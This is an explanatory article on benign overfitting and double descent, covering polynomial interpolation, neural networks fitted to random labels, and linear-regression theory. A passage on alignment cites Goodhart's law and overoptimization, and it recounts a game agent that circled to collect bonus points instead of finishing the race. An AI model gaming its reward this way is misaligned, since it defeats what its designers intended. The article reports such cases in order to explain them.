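# Benign overfitting and double descent: does fitting training data exactly lead to extreme behavior?

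## What it means to fit training data exactly, and why people expect harm from it

Some statistical models, including large neural networks, fit every training example exactly, even those with wrong answers, and still predict new examples nearly as well as any model could. This is called benign overfitting. In a related pattern called double descent, a model's error on new data falls as the model grows, rises to a peak at about the size where the model first fits its training data exactly, and then falls again. Both surprised many people, because statistics textbooks had long taught that a perfect fit is a warning sign. Both also come up in a dispute about AI risk. Some writers expect a system that reaches the optimum of its training objective to behave pathologically in other situations, while others reply that neural networks routinely reach that optimum and still predict well.

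A polynomial that passes through a handful of points is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

### Training data, noise and the best achievable error

A training set is a list of inputs, each paired with a label, which is the value a model should predict. The model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the training loss, which measures the gap between the model's outputs and the labels. For curve fitting, the loss is usually the average squared difference. A model that matches every label has a training loss of zero, and statisticians say it interpolates the data.

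When a model is used, its error on examples outside the training data matters most. Statisticians usually assume that training examples and new ones are drawn independently from the same distribution, meaning that a single source produces them all and no draw affects another. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, a philosophical study of the subject, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature, though one that both sides of the debate over exact fitting accept. Test error is the average error on new examples drawn from that distribution.

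Labels usually contain some random error that can't be predicted from the inputs, such as the jitter of an imprecise instrument. This label noise sets a lower limit, called the Bayes error, on any predictor's expected error on new data. If readings scatter around a true curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, even someone who knew the curve would predict new readings with a mean squared error of 0.01.

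When a model fits noisy labels exactly, the overfitting is benign if test error still approaches the Bayes error as data accumulate, tempered if it settles above that level, and catastrophic if the predictions become useless. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) use the same three terms in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review for physicists. "Benign overfitting" sounds contradictory to many people because they take "overfitting" to imply bad prediction. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of the statistical theory, uses the word literally, to mean a closer fit than one should expect, and treats the quality of prediction separately.

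### Eleven points on Runge's function

Runge's function, 1/(1+25x²), is a smooth bump that peaks at 1 when x = 0 and falls to about 0.04 at x = −1 and x = 1. We can sample it without noise at eleven equally spaced points from −1 to 1. A polynomial of degree 10 has eleven coefficients, one for each point, and exactly one such polynomial passes through all eleven points.

The polynomial's training loss is zero, but it is badly wrong near the ends of the interval. At x = 0.95 the function is 0.042 and the polynomial is 1.92. Wein and Wojtowytsch (2026), in *The double descent and Runge phenomena in overparametrized polynomial interpolation*, recall the classical result that the largest error grows without limit as the degree and the number of equally spaced points increase together. They call the example "an entirely deterministic mechanism for overfitting".

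Noise makes the problem worse. Suppose someone records the value at x = 0 as 1.1 instead of 1. The degree-10 curve has to pass through the wrong value, and this moves it by 0.6 at x = 0.95, near the end of the interval. That is six times the size of the original mistake.

A polynomial of degree 2,000 has 2,001 coefficients but still only eleven points to fit, so it is overparameterized, meaning it has more adjustable numbers than an exact fit requires. Infinitely many polynomials of this degree pass through the points, so choosing one requires a rule. A common rule is to take the minimum-norm interpolator, which is the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares.

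The meaning of "small coefficients" depends on whether the polynomial is built from plain powers of x or from another family, such as the Chebyshev polynomials. The k-th Chebyshev polynomial, written T_k, is a wave on the interval that oscillates faster as k rises. Wein and Wojtowytsch describe a scaled version in which T_k is divided by √(k^(2s)+1), where s sets the strength of the scaling. Fast waves then need large coefficients to make any difference, so the minimum-norm solution contains little of them. The last column below shows the solution for the eleven points with s = 1.

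| x | Runge's function | Degree 10 | Degree 2,000, scaled basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | −0.23 | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 1.92 | 0.05 |

At x = 0.1 the small polynomial is slightly more accurate than the degree-2,000 one, but toward the ends of the interval the degree-2,000 polynomial is much more accurate. It stays within about 0.07 of Runge's function over the whole interval. It still passes through the misread value at x = 0, but the misreading has little effect far from that point, moving the curve by less than 0.001 at x = 0.95.

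Both curves fit the data exactly, but they differ in how far they are from the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can first match all its data. For linear models, ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified* places this threshold where the number of parameters equals the number of training examples. The degree-10 polynomial is at the threshold, so the data points completely determine its shape.

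### A floor that many functions share

Zero is the lowest value that a squared loss can take, which makes any exact fit a global optimum of training. People often say "the global optimum" as if it picked out one model with one way of behaving. For an overparameterized model it does not, and the eleven points show why. Consider the product

w(x) = x(x²−0.04)(x²−0.16)(x²−0.36)(x²−0.64)(x²−1),

which equals zero at all eleven points and nowhere else. Add any multiple of w to the degree-10 polynomial and the result still fits perfectly. Add −118,000 times w, and the curve at x = 0.95 stands at about 1,000. Every number on the real line is available there, at no cost in training loss.

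So the training loss doesn't determine what the curve does between the data points. That depends on inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learning method choose one exact fit over another. In the example, it consists of the minimum-norm rule and the scaling of the basis. Wein and Wojtowytsch prove that without the scaling, using ordinary Chebyshev polynomials, the minimum-norm curve shrinks toward zero, on average over the interval, as the degree rises. It still passes through every data point, but it stays close to zero between them, and for most bump-shaped functions a constant equal to the average label would do better.

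*Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) gives a formula for how much of the true signal a minimum-norm fit preserves, worked out for sine and cosine waves sampled at evenly spaced points. Some fast waves match a slow one at every sampled point, so the data are not enough to distinguish them. The minimum-norm fit divides the signal among all of these waves. The true wave's share is its squared weight divided by the sum of the squared weights of the whole group. With ten indistinguishable waves of equal weight, the true wave keeps a tenth of the signal. If it has ten times the weight of each of the others, its share is 100/109, or about 92 percent. Petersen and Zech (2024) cover the same finding in two exercises in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, one to show that the unscaled fit fails and the other to find a scaling that makes it work.

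No basis is right for every target function. Using powers of x, Wein and Wojtowytsch found high-degree interpolants that were "spectacularly good approximants" for an exponential curve. For Runge's function, the same method produced large swings near the ends of the interval, even when the points were bunched toward the ends. With points arranged that way, the unique lowest-degree interpolant converges to the function as the number of points grows. They observed the swings in numerical experiments but have not proved that they occur.

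Lavie and colleagues fitted noisy samples of several functions with Legendre polynomials, another standard family, and found that any sufficiently high degree past the threshold gave good results. They credit a detail of the family's standard definition: higher-degree members are smaller, so a minimum-norm fit puts more weight on low degrees. Performance depended far less on the exact strength of this weighting than the small models' performance depended on the choice of degree. Wein and Wojtowytsch conjecture that this basis eventually fails too, with its interpolants also shrinking to zero as the degree grows, but they expect the decay to be logarithmic in the degree. At degree 1,000, with fifteen points, the curves in their plots still roughly follow the target, so the two accounts need not conflict in practice.

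Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, generalizes from a similar case, a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of x. The polynomial fits simple data with a simple curve and complicated data reasonably well, and it can also fit pure noise perfectly. The penalty is an example of what Wilson calls a soft inductive bias, which favors some solutions without ruling any out. His broader claim that nothing about benign overfitting is special to neural networks is disputed, but the polynomial does show that benign overfitting can occur without a neural network.

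### Why people expected harm

The older advice was to keep models small. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, sums up decades of learning theory in the phrase "not more expressive than necessary" and illustrates it with a degree-3 and a degree-8 polynomial fitted to the same points. A model that is too simple misses real structure (underfitting), while one that is too flexible fits noise as well as structure. In this view, the best size is somewhere between the two, and test error plotted against model size forms a U.

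The advice rests on theorems about capacity, which is roughly the ability of a class of models to fit any labels. Straight-line classifiers have less capacity than quadratic ones, and the class of all polynomial classifiers has infinite capacity. If a class has finite capacity and the sample is large enough, then with high probability training error is close to true error for every model in the class at once, so a good fit is trustworthy evidence of good prediction. Capacity is not the same as parameter count. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of curves sin(αx), which has a single parameter and infinite capacity.

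These theorems provide a guarantee when model capacity is low. They do not imply that a high-capacity model must predict badly, although many readers concluded that they do. Bounds of this type also cannot guarantee that a model that fits noisy labels exactly will predict well. If noise makes even the best possible classifier wrong on a fraction q of cases, an exact fit has a training error of zero and a true error of at least q, so the gap between them remains at least q however much data one collects. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the classical theory is still true in such cases but no longer informative.

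*Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (Curth, 2024) gives another reason why people expect exact fits to do harm. Many textbook results concern fixed designs, in which the inputs stay the same and only the noisy labels are redrawn. At the original eleven points, every exact fit predicts the old labels, including their noise. Its squared error against new labels therefore averages twice the noise variance, whereas the true curve's error averages the noise variance itself. The degree-10 and degree-2,000 polynomials differ only at new inputs, where machine learning models are evaluated, so the fixed-design results are correct but don't show how well either polynomial predicts there.

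Wilson is harsher on Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook, which shows Bayesian model comparison favoring a polynomial of intermediate order. Wilson thinks this result came from treating all coefficients alike, and that the comparison could have favored a polynomial of any order if it had penalized higher-order coefficients more heavily.

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, have a related worry. They treat curve fitting as one of the simplest cases of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking a goal once someone optimizes hard for the measure. A curve that matches the data perfectly will predictably be wrong when extended beyond the data. A penalty on complicated curves can fix that. But suppose the curve represents human ratings of possible actions, and a machine picks the action with the highest predicted rating. The machine will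 tend to pick an action whose rating the curve overestimates, because overestimates raise predicted ratings. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, and it persists even when the fit improves from bad to fairly good.

The degree-10 polynomial supports the worry. Runge's function is highest at x = 0, but the polynomial is highest near x = 0.94, where it reaches 1.96 and the true value is 0.04. A machine that used the polynomial to find the function's highest point would choose almost the worst point available. The degree-2,000 curve correctly peaks at x = 0, but if someone had mistakenly recorded a value of 1.5 at x = 0.8, it would peak there instead. The example also leaves out a hard step in real problems, where someone must first turn a messy situation into numbers.

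### Four meanings of "extreme behavior"

The textbook warning is about predictions between the training points, while the alignment worry is about behavior beyond them and what a search over inputs will find. Arguments about exact fitting often shift between these concerns, though evidence about one may have little bearing on the others.

Test error measures *error on new examples of the same kind*. The new inputs come from the same source as the old ones, here the interval from −1 to 1, and each input is weighted by how often it occurs. By this measure, the degree-10 polynomial does badly and the much larger model does well. Nearly all the theorems on benign overfitting use this measure.

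*Large error on inputs from elsewhere* arises under distribution shift, when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it trained on. At x = 2, where Runge's function is about 0.01, the degree-10 polynomial gives roughly −122,000, and the degree-2,000 polynomial gives a number more than a thousand digits long. The degree-2,000 polynomial had low test error only because every test example came from inside the interval. Wein and Wojtowytsch saw a milder form of this with another function. Their high-degree curves looked identical to the target inside the interval but changed rapidly just past its edge.

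*Failure on inputs found by search* can happen even when such inputs are so rare that they barely affect the average error. The standard case is the adversarial example. Petersen and Zech define this as an altered input that lies within a small distance of the original and belongs to the same true class, but that the classifier gets wrong after getting the original right. In their illustration, a network labels a photograph of a panda as a wombat after a change that people can't see. A random sample of photographs might never contain such an image, but an attacker searches for one deliberately. In effect, so does any procedure that searches for the input with the highest predicted score. Researchers call it overoptimization when the search pushes a proxy score so high that the quality it stood for begins to fall.

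*Pursuit of a score by unintended means* requires a system that acts, so a fitted curve can't be an example of it. OpenAI once trained an agent to play the boat-racing game Coast Runners, using the game's score as the reward. The agent learned to steer in a circle and repeatedly collect the same three bonus items, crashing and catching fire, without ever finishing the race. It scored very well, but the designers had wanted it to win races and had assumed that a high score would require winning. Distribution shift doesn't explain this behavior, because the agent was playing the same game it had trained on.

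## Neural networks trained on wrong labels, and the second fall in test error

Researchers can write down a rule that selects one exact polynomial fit, but they don't do this for neural networks. Instead, they usually train a network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from random parameters and repeatedly uses a small batch of examples to adjust them in the direction that lowers the loss. The exact fit that results depends on this procedure and the network's architecture, and most of what researchers know about it comes from experiments.

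### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave random labels to all 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, so nothing in a picture could help predict its label. With the training settings unchanged, a network with 1.6 million parameters still reached 100 percent accuracy on the training set, and training took only slightly longer than with true labels. The network scored 9.78 percent on test images, about what guessing would give. The same network trained on the true labels also reached 100 percent on the training set, but scored 85.75 percent on the test images.

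Neither run used regularization, which means techniques that discourage complicated fits. Adding it raised the test score on true labels to about 89 percent, but most of the network's success did not depend on it. The networks could also fit images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network matched 95 percent of the random labels.

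A large enough network can fit any labels exactly. Zhang and colleagues proved that one hidden layer and 2n + d weights are enough for n examples, where d is the number of input values per example. The proof projects the examples onto a line, so that each becomes a different number, and places a hinge just before each number. A hinge is a function that is zero up to some point and follows a sloped line after it. Working from left to right, one can choose each hinge's slope to match the next example's label without changing the output at earlier examples. For their cropped version of CIFAR-10, about 102,000 weights are enough.

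Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why the experiment counts against the idea that training only ever reaches a simple subset of the functions a network can represent. If the subset were simple, classical theory would apply to it, and training error would stay close to true error. Random labels force true error up, so training error would have risen too, but it stayed at zero.

Zhang and colleagues also tried milder corruption, in which each image received a random class with probability p. The networks fit the training set exactly at every p. Test error rose steadily as p increased and approached 90 percent, the error rate of guessing, as p approached 1. So the networks still learned from the remaining correct labels while memorizing the wrong ones. The experiment doesn't show how much of the added error came from memorizing wrong labels and how much from having fewer correct ones.

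Fitting the training data closely sometimes lowered test accuracy even with the original labels. On ImageNet without regularization, the network finished with 99.5 percent accuracy on the training images and 59.8 percent on the test images, but it had reached 63.2 percent on the test images earlier in training. The researchers used the test scores to find that earlier point, so someone choosing when to stop without them might gain less. On CIFAR-10, they saw no benefit from stopping early.

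### Exact fits that predict badly

A network trained on random labels has nothing useful to learn, so its failure on new images is no surprise. It is less obvious that a network could fit *correct* labels perfectly and still predict badly. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, a project of Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland, produced such networks by "poisoning" the loss:

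loss = (1 − β) × average of −log p on the training set + β × average of −log(1 − p) on the poison set

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label, and the poison set contains extra examples from the same source. The first term is the usual one and is low when the network gets the training examples right, while the second is low when it gets the poison examples wrong. The number β sets the balance between them. A large enough network can bring both terms close to zero.

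On a toy problem with two classes arranged in a spiral, the poisoned networks fit the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 percent on test data, where guessing would score 50 percent. Ordinary training reached 98.5 percent. On photographs of house numbers, the poisoned network scored 28.2 percent and the ordinary one 97.1 percent, though both started from the same weights and fit the training set perfectly. Guessing uniformly among the ten digits would score 10 percent, so poisoning brought test accuracy close to chance only on the toy problem.

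On the toy problem, Huang and colleagues also started the poisoned training from many points along an ordinary training run, and they found a bad fit near each one.

Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary training misses these fits because their basins have much less volume than those of good fits. A basin is the region of parameter space around an exact fit where the loss stays low. The good fits had wider basins, and in high dimensions a small difference in width becomes an enormous difference in volume. In a network with 270,000 parameters, a basin that is 10 percent wider in every direction has a volume larger by a factor with more than 11,000 digits. For the house numbers, Huang and colleagues estimated that the good basins were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger, so a search that starts at random is very unlikely to end in a bad one.

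*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) repeated the poisoning on subsets of CIFAR-10 and of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Adding wrong labels equal to about 3 percent of the training set was enough to make the basins noticeably smaller, though some CIFAR-10 runs with few wrong labels were exceptions. The volume account is plausible, but rescaling a network's parameters can change a basin's volume without changing any prediction, and Huang and colleagues left open how best to define volume.

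The optimizer seems to matter less than the architecture. Huang and colleagues trained one network with thirteen methods, two of which did not use gradients, and it predicted well with all of them. By contrast, a linear model built from pixels and products of pixels scored only 49 percent on CIFAR-10 test images, while their main network scored 92 percent. The linear model had about as many parameters as the network and also fit the training images perfectly.

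The preference for wide basins can also lead training to the wrong boundary. Huang and colleagues placed rings of red and blue points very close together, which left almost no room on either side of the correct circular boundary. Ordinary training missed the circle and fit the data with an irregular boundary that picked out individual red points.

These experiments support part of the worry about global optima. Many global optima predict badly, even on new examples of the same kind, as happens with polynomials. But Huang and colleagues had to deliberately reward wrong answers to reach the bad optima.

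### The peak at the interpolation threshold

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) asked how test error changes as a model grows past the point where it fits the training data exactly. They named the pattern they found "double descent", although Wilson traces it to work by the physicist Manfred Opper about three decades earlier.

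Their clearest case is a simplified network that adds up N waves with randomly chosen directions and frequencies. Training sets only the amount of each wave, and when several solutions fit the data exactly, they used the one with the minimum norm. They trained the network on 10,000 images from MNIST. As N grew, test error fell and then rose in the textbook U, peaking at N = 10,000, where the model first fit its data exactly. At that size it could not classify new digits. With more waves, the error fell again to below the lowest point of the U.

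They also trained all the weights of networks with one hidden layer, using 4,000 images of digits. Each network had ten outputs, one for each digit, so they expected an exact fit to need about 4,000 × 10 = 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. Test error peaked at about that size. They added no wrong labels in these experiments. The peak covered a narrow range of sizes, so a researcher who tried only a few sizes could miss it.

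Belkin and colleagues attribute the second fall in test error to smaller coefficients. A larger model can fit the data exactly in more ways, some with smaller coefficients and smoother curves. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, going from 40 to 4,000 random features cut the scaled norm of the coefficients from about 695 to 159. The same effect made the degree-2,000 polynomial better behaved than the degree-10 one.

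Zhang and colleagues had already found a reason not to rely on the norm alone. They fit MNIST exactly with a minimum-norm method and got a test error of 1.2 percent. Preprocessing the images with a wavelet transform halved the error to 0.6 percent but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. A small norm can help rank exact fits within one family of models, but it is a poor guide for comparing fits from different families.

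Counting parameters doesn't reliably locate the threshold, either. Huang and colleagues fit all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with a network of 269,722 parameters, about half of what the "examples times outputs" rule would require. Getting every class right is easier than matching all ten outputs exactly, and how much a network can fit also depends on how long it trains.

### Width, training time and sample size

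In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) therefore defined the threshold using a training procedure's effective model complexity, which is the largest number of examples that it can fit, on average, with a training error close to zero. They conjectured that when this number is far below or far above the size of the training set, any change that raises it will lower test error. When the two are about equal, such a change may raise or lower test error. They called the conjecture informal because they had no precise definition of "far".

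To test it, they varied the width of several kinds of network and trained each for a long time, often for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the data. They also gave a chosen fraction of the training images a random wrong label, which stayed fixed during training. The table gives their main results for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and translation. ResNet18 and the five-layer network are image classifiers, and the Transformer is the type of network used in modern language models.

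| Data | Network | Wrong labels added | Second fall as width grows? | Second fall as training continues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | five-layer network | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10 | five-layer network | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | none | no, a plateau | no |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 10–20% | yes | yes |
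| Translation | Transformer | none | yes | no |

When a peak appeared, it was near the width at which the network could just fit its training set, but its height varied widely. In a blog post about the paper, Nakkiran and colleagues call the peak without added noise "much smaller and easy to miss".

The last column concerns a single network as it trains. With 20 percent wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the test error of a wide ResNet18 fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and then fell again. For a medium-sized network that could only just fit the data by the end of training, test error followed the textbook U-shaped curve, falling and then rising, so stopping early was best. The smallest networks never reached the threshold, and their test error kept falling. In some runs with 10 percent wrong labels, test error was lower at the end of training than at its first minimum, so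 training longer had undone the overfitting.

More data could also hurt. A larger training set needs a larger network to fit it, so the peak in test error moves toward larger networks, and a network that had been past the peak may end up on it. Transformers of certain sizes translated worse after training on 18,000 sentence pairs than after training on 4,000. Image networks near the threshold did not improve with four times as much data.

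On small arithmetic tasks, a network can reach perfect accuracy on its training examples while still failing on new ones, then begin to get the new ones right much later in the same run. This is called grokking, or delayed generalization. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) explains both grokking and double descent as a competition inside the network between circuits that memorize examples and circuits that compute the general rule. Its experiments used modular addition, in which two numbers are added and the remainder is kept after division by a fixed number. As the explanation predicted, double descent across increasing network sizes was more likely with fewer training examples. With 3,000 examples, the pattern was more pronounced on a harder task that squared the sum.

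### Why wrong labels raise the peak, and what lowers it

Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that at the threshold, effectively only one model fits the training data exactly, and wrong labels distort it. A wider network has many exact fits, and SGD tends to find one that fits the wrong labels without much effect elsewhere. The two polynomials fitted to Runge's function illustrate this intuition, which Nakkiran and colleagues can justify for linear models but not yet for deep networks. For linear regression, mathematicians have an exact formula for the peak.

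Wrong labels also shift the peak in test error toward larger networks, because they are harder to fit than right ones and a network must be wider to match them all. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found both this shift and a stronger peak. It also stresses that deep networks don't always show a peak.

The peak in test error may not require random errors in the labels. Nakkiran and colleagues think the underlying cause is a mismatch between the model and the task. They imagine labels altered by a fixed rule too complicated for the network to learn. The labels would contain no true randomness, and an ideal predictor could undo the rule, but the network would show the same peak. This explanation would fit the results on CIFAR-100 and translation, where peaks appeared with no added noise.

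Regularization lowers the peak in test error by keeping the network from fitting every label, or by steering it toward smaller parameters. The simplest kind is early stopping. Most of the effects Nakkiran and colleagues found disappeared when they stopped each run at the best moment, though ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 still showed a peak. They list one test of weight decay, which penalizes large parameters. With 20 percent of the labels wrong, test error still fell a second time, so the strength of the penalty presumably matters. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that ordinary training practices such as early stopping may explain why double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

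Averaging networks works differently, because each one can still fit all the wrong labels. Networks that start from different random parameters make different errors away from the training points, and these partly cancel. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) measured this disagreement by training ten networks of each width and checking whether images that one network represented as similar were also similar in another. Agreement fell as test error climbed toward its peak, and rose again in wider networks. Averaging should therefore help most near the peak, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that it helped considerably there. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) cites a related result in which averaging over many different solutions removed the peak.

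### What the horizontal axis measures

Some second falls in test error may result from how researchers draw the graph. Belkin and colleagues also reported double descent in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They first allowed a single tree more and more leaves until it could fit all 10,000 training digits, then fixed the number of leaves and added more trees. On a graph that joins the two stages, test error peaks where the first stage ends and the second begins.

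Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, object that such a graph combines two kinds of complexity. Adding leaves makes one tree fit more closely, while adding trees averages away the errors of individual trees. The second fall begins where the experimenter switches from adding leaves to adding trees, so switching at another point would move it away from the interpolation threshold. They make a similar argument about linear regression on random features. Once the features outnumber the n examples, the model can fit only n independent directions, and further features only improve the choice of directions. When they plotted test error against the number of parameters the model effectively uses on new inputs, instead of the raw parameter count, the double descent curves took more traditional shapes.

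Their analysis covers trees, boosting (another way of combining simple models) and linear methods, but not deep networks, where increasing the width involves no visible switch from one procedure to another. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) later applied the same kind of measure to networks trained on CIFAR-10. As width increased, the effective number of parameters used on training inputs kept rising, but the number used on test inputs fell once the network passed the threshold. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* found a similar decline in effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data determine.

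So very wide networks may be simpler than narrower ones in a sense that matters for prediction, and the old rule that excess complexity hurts may still hold under a better definition of complexity. The rule that an exact fit is a warning sign would still fail, because the widest networks match every training label however one counts their parameters.

### The universal-compression account

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, approach the peak through coding theory. They measure test loss by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the label that actually occurred. This is also the ideal length of a code for that label when someone bases the code on the model's probabilities. Loss beyond the unavoidable minimum is then wasted code length, and they prove that it is at most the sum of four terms:

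- an approximation-and-shift term, which compares the model's loss on the real data with its loss if the data had come from the closest model in the class;
- batch regret, the price that even the best predictor pays for not knowing which model in the class is the true one;
- a prior cost, the extra loss from giving the models a particular set of starting weights;
- the gap between a single fitted model and a Bayes predictor, which averages over all the models and gives more weight to those that fit the data well.

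Batch regret never falls as the class of models grows, so it can't cause the second fall in test error. Cheng and Spiegel suspect that the gap in the last term causes it.

They tested this on five-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 with entirely random labels. A network that gives every class a probability of one tenth is exactly right in that setting, so the first term is zero. To approximate the Bayes predictor, they added random noise to the training steps, so that each run moved among well-fitting networks, and then averaged the predictions from eight runs. Near the threshold, ordinary networks were confidently wrong. Their average test loss was 8.66, which corresponds to giving the label that occurred a probability of about 1 in 5,800. The averaged predictor had a loss of 2.30, the same as a uniform guess. Classification error would not have shown this difference, because no predictor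 can beat 90 percent error on random labels.

With 20 percent wrong labels, the averaged predictor again showed no pronounced peak in cross-entropy. Averaging ordinary SGD networks also worked, but it took many of them; 32 were enough to remove the peak in classification error at the same share of wrong labels. With entirely random labels, averaging 16 networks lowered the peak in cross-entropy but did not remove it.

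This is good evidence that the peak depends heavily on using a single fitted network, but it is not a full explanation. The four terms give an upper limit on the loss, and Cheng and Spiegel have not shown how close that limit is to the actual loss for deep networks. They did not estimate batch regret or the prior cost in these experiments, and they can't be sure that their noisy runs had settled into the right average. Their networks were also small by current standards.

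### How low the error falls

In the experiments of Belkin and colleagues, large models that fit their data exactly usually predicted better than the best small model. This comparison does not show how far the large models' error was above the Bayes error.

When training labels are wrong, the answer also depends on whether the test labels are wrong too. Nakkiran and colleagues plotted one curve for ResNet18 with 15 percent wrong labels using test labels with the same noise. Even a perfect classifier would have 15 percent error on those labels, and one that mistook the true class of 10 percent of the images would have about 23 percent. Most of their other curves use correct test labels. Random mistakes at these rates leave the true class as the most common label for any kind of image, so the lowest possible error on correct labels is the same as without noise. Any error above that minimum comes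 from what the network learned from its flawed training set.

Umar and colleagues also tested on correct labels, and found that noise affected a network's final outputs more than its hidden layers. In very wide networks, the hidden layers came to represent images in nearly the same way whether or not a moderate share of the training labels were wrong. But the final outputs of networks trained on the same noisy labels still disagreed with one another, and disagreed more when there was more noise. The test error leveled off above zero.

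A double descent curve plots test error as the model grows and the training set stays fixed. Whether overfitting is benign, tempered or catastrophic depends on how test error changes as the training set grows too. Test error can fall a second time and still level off well above the Bayes error.

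## Linear regression: the conditions under which fitting noise is harmless

For linear regression, mathematicians can calculate the excess error of an exact fit, which is how far its error is above the Bayes error. A linear model multiplies each of an input's p features by a coefficient and adds the results. Suppose the labels come from such a model plus random noise with variance σ², and someone fits a linear model to n examples. The Bayes error is then σ².

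### The exact fit that gradient descent finds

Of the infinitely many exact fits available when p is larger than n, gradient descent that starts with all coefficients at zero always ends at the same one. The gradient of the squared error on an example is a multiple of that example's input, so each step adds some combination of the training inputs to the coefficients. The coefficients therefore remain a weighted sum of the training inputs throughout, and only one such sum fits the data exactly. Any other exact fit equals this one plus a vector at right angles to all the training inputs. The extra vector changes no training prediction and, by Pythagoras's theorem, makes the coefficient vector longer. Gradient descent thus ends at the minimum-norm interpolator, which has the formula

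β̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

where the rows of X are the training inputs and y is the list of labels.

The formula is linear in y, and each label is a signal plus noise, so the fitted coefficients are the sum of those the method would produce from the signal alone and from the noise alone. Averaged over the noise, the excess error is also the sum of the error from lost signal and the error from fitted noise.

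### Inputs that vary equally in every direction

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, calculated both parts for large n and p. In their simplest case, the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The answer depends on the ratio γ = p/n. The error from fitted noise is

σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1, and σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1.

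Below the threshold, the fit loses no signal. Above it, the n training inputs span only n of the p directions, so the fit recovers a fraction 1/γ of the signal's variance and loses the rest.

| Parameters per example (γ) | Error from fitted noise | Signal lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9σ² | none |
| 1.1 | 10σ² | 9% |
| 2 | σ² | 50% |
| 10 | 0.11σ² | 90% |

As γ grows, the noise becomes harmless, but the overfitting is not benign because the model also loses signal. With ten parameters per example (γ = 10), the fit contains all the noise in the training labels, and this noise adds only 11 percent of σ² to the test error. However, the model has lost most of the signal. If the signal's variance is 5σ², the total excess error is about 4.6σ², barely better than the 5σ² from always predicting zero. Past the threshold, the lowest excess error is about 3.5σ², near γ = 1.8, whereas a model with half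 as many parameters as examples has an excess error of σ².

### Small singular values and the peak

Both formulas grow without limit as γ approaches 1. A case with two examples shows why. The inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), both true coefficients are zero, and noise changes only the second label, from 0 to 0.1. The inputs differ only slightly, and only in the second feature, so fitting both labels exactly requires a large second coefficient. The fitted coefficients are 0 and 1, so the prediction at a new input of (0, 1) is 1, ten times the noise.

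Adding a third feature that equals 1 for the first input and −1 for the second makes the inputs clearly different, and the minimum-norm fit uses this difference. The coefficients become about 0.050, 0.005 and −0.050, and the prediction at (0, 1, 0) falls to 0.005.

The ICLR Blogposts tutorial *Double Descent Demystified*, by Schaeffer and colleagues, gives the general version. The noise changes the prediction at a new input x by a sum of terms of the form

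(1/s) × (x · v) × (u · e).

Here v is a direction in feature space, u is the matching pattern across the training examples, and e is the list of errors that even the best linear model makes on the training labels. The singular value s measures how much the training inputs vary along v. If they vary only a little, the fit divides by a number close to zero. In the example, the smallest singular value is 0.07 with two features and 1.41 with three.

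Very small singular values are most likely when n and p are about equal. Each new example is less likely than the one before to vary much in a direction the others have missed. When n equals p, nearly all the information about the last remaining direction comes from the last example, which usually varies little in that direction. More examples would add information about that direction, while more features would give each example many directions that the others miss.

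Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on three real data sets covering life expectancy, California house prices and diabetes. The test error of ordinary linear regression peaked sharply on all three. The peak disappeared when they removed the small singular values, when they kept the test inputs out of the poorly covered directions, and when they replaced the labels with ones that a linear model could match perfectly. The errors in e don't have to be random, as Nakkiran and colleagues suspected for neural networks.

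### Where the noise goes

In the equal-variance case, the signal is spread over the same directions that absorb the noise. Overfitting can be benign when the signal lies in a few directions along which inputs vary a lot, and a very large number of other directions, along which they vary little, absorb the noise.

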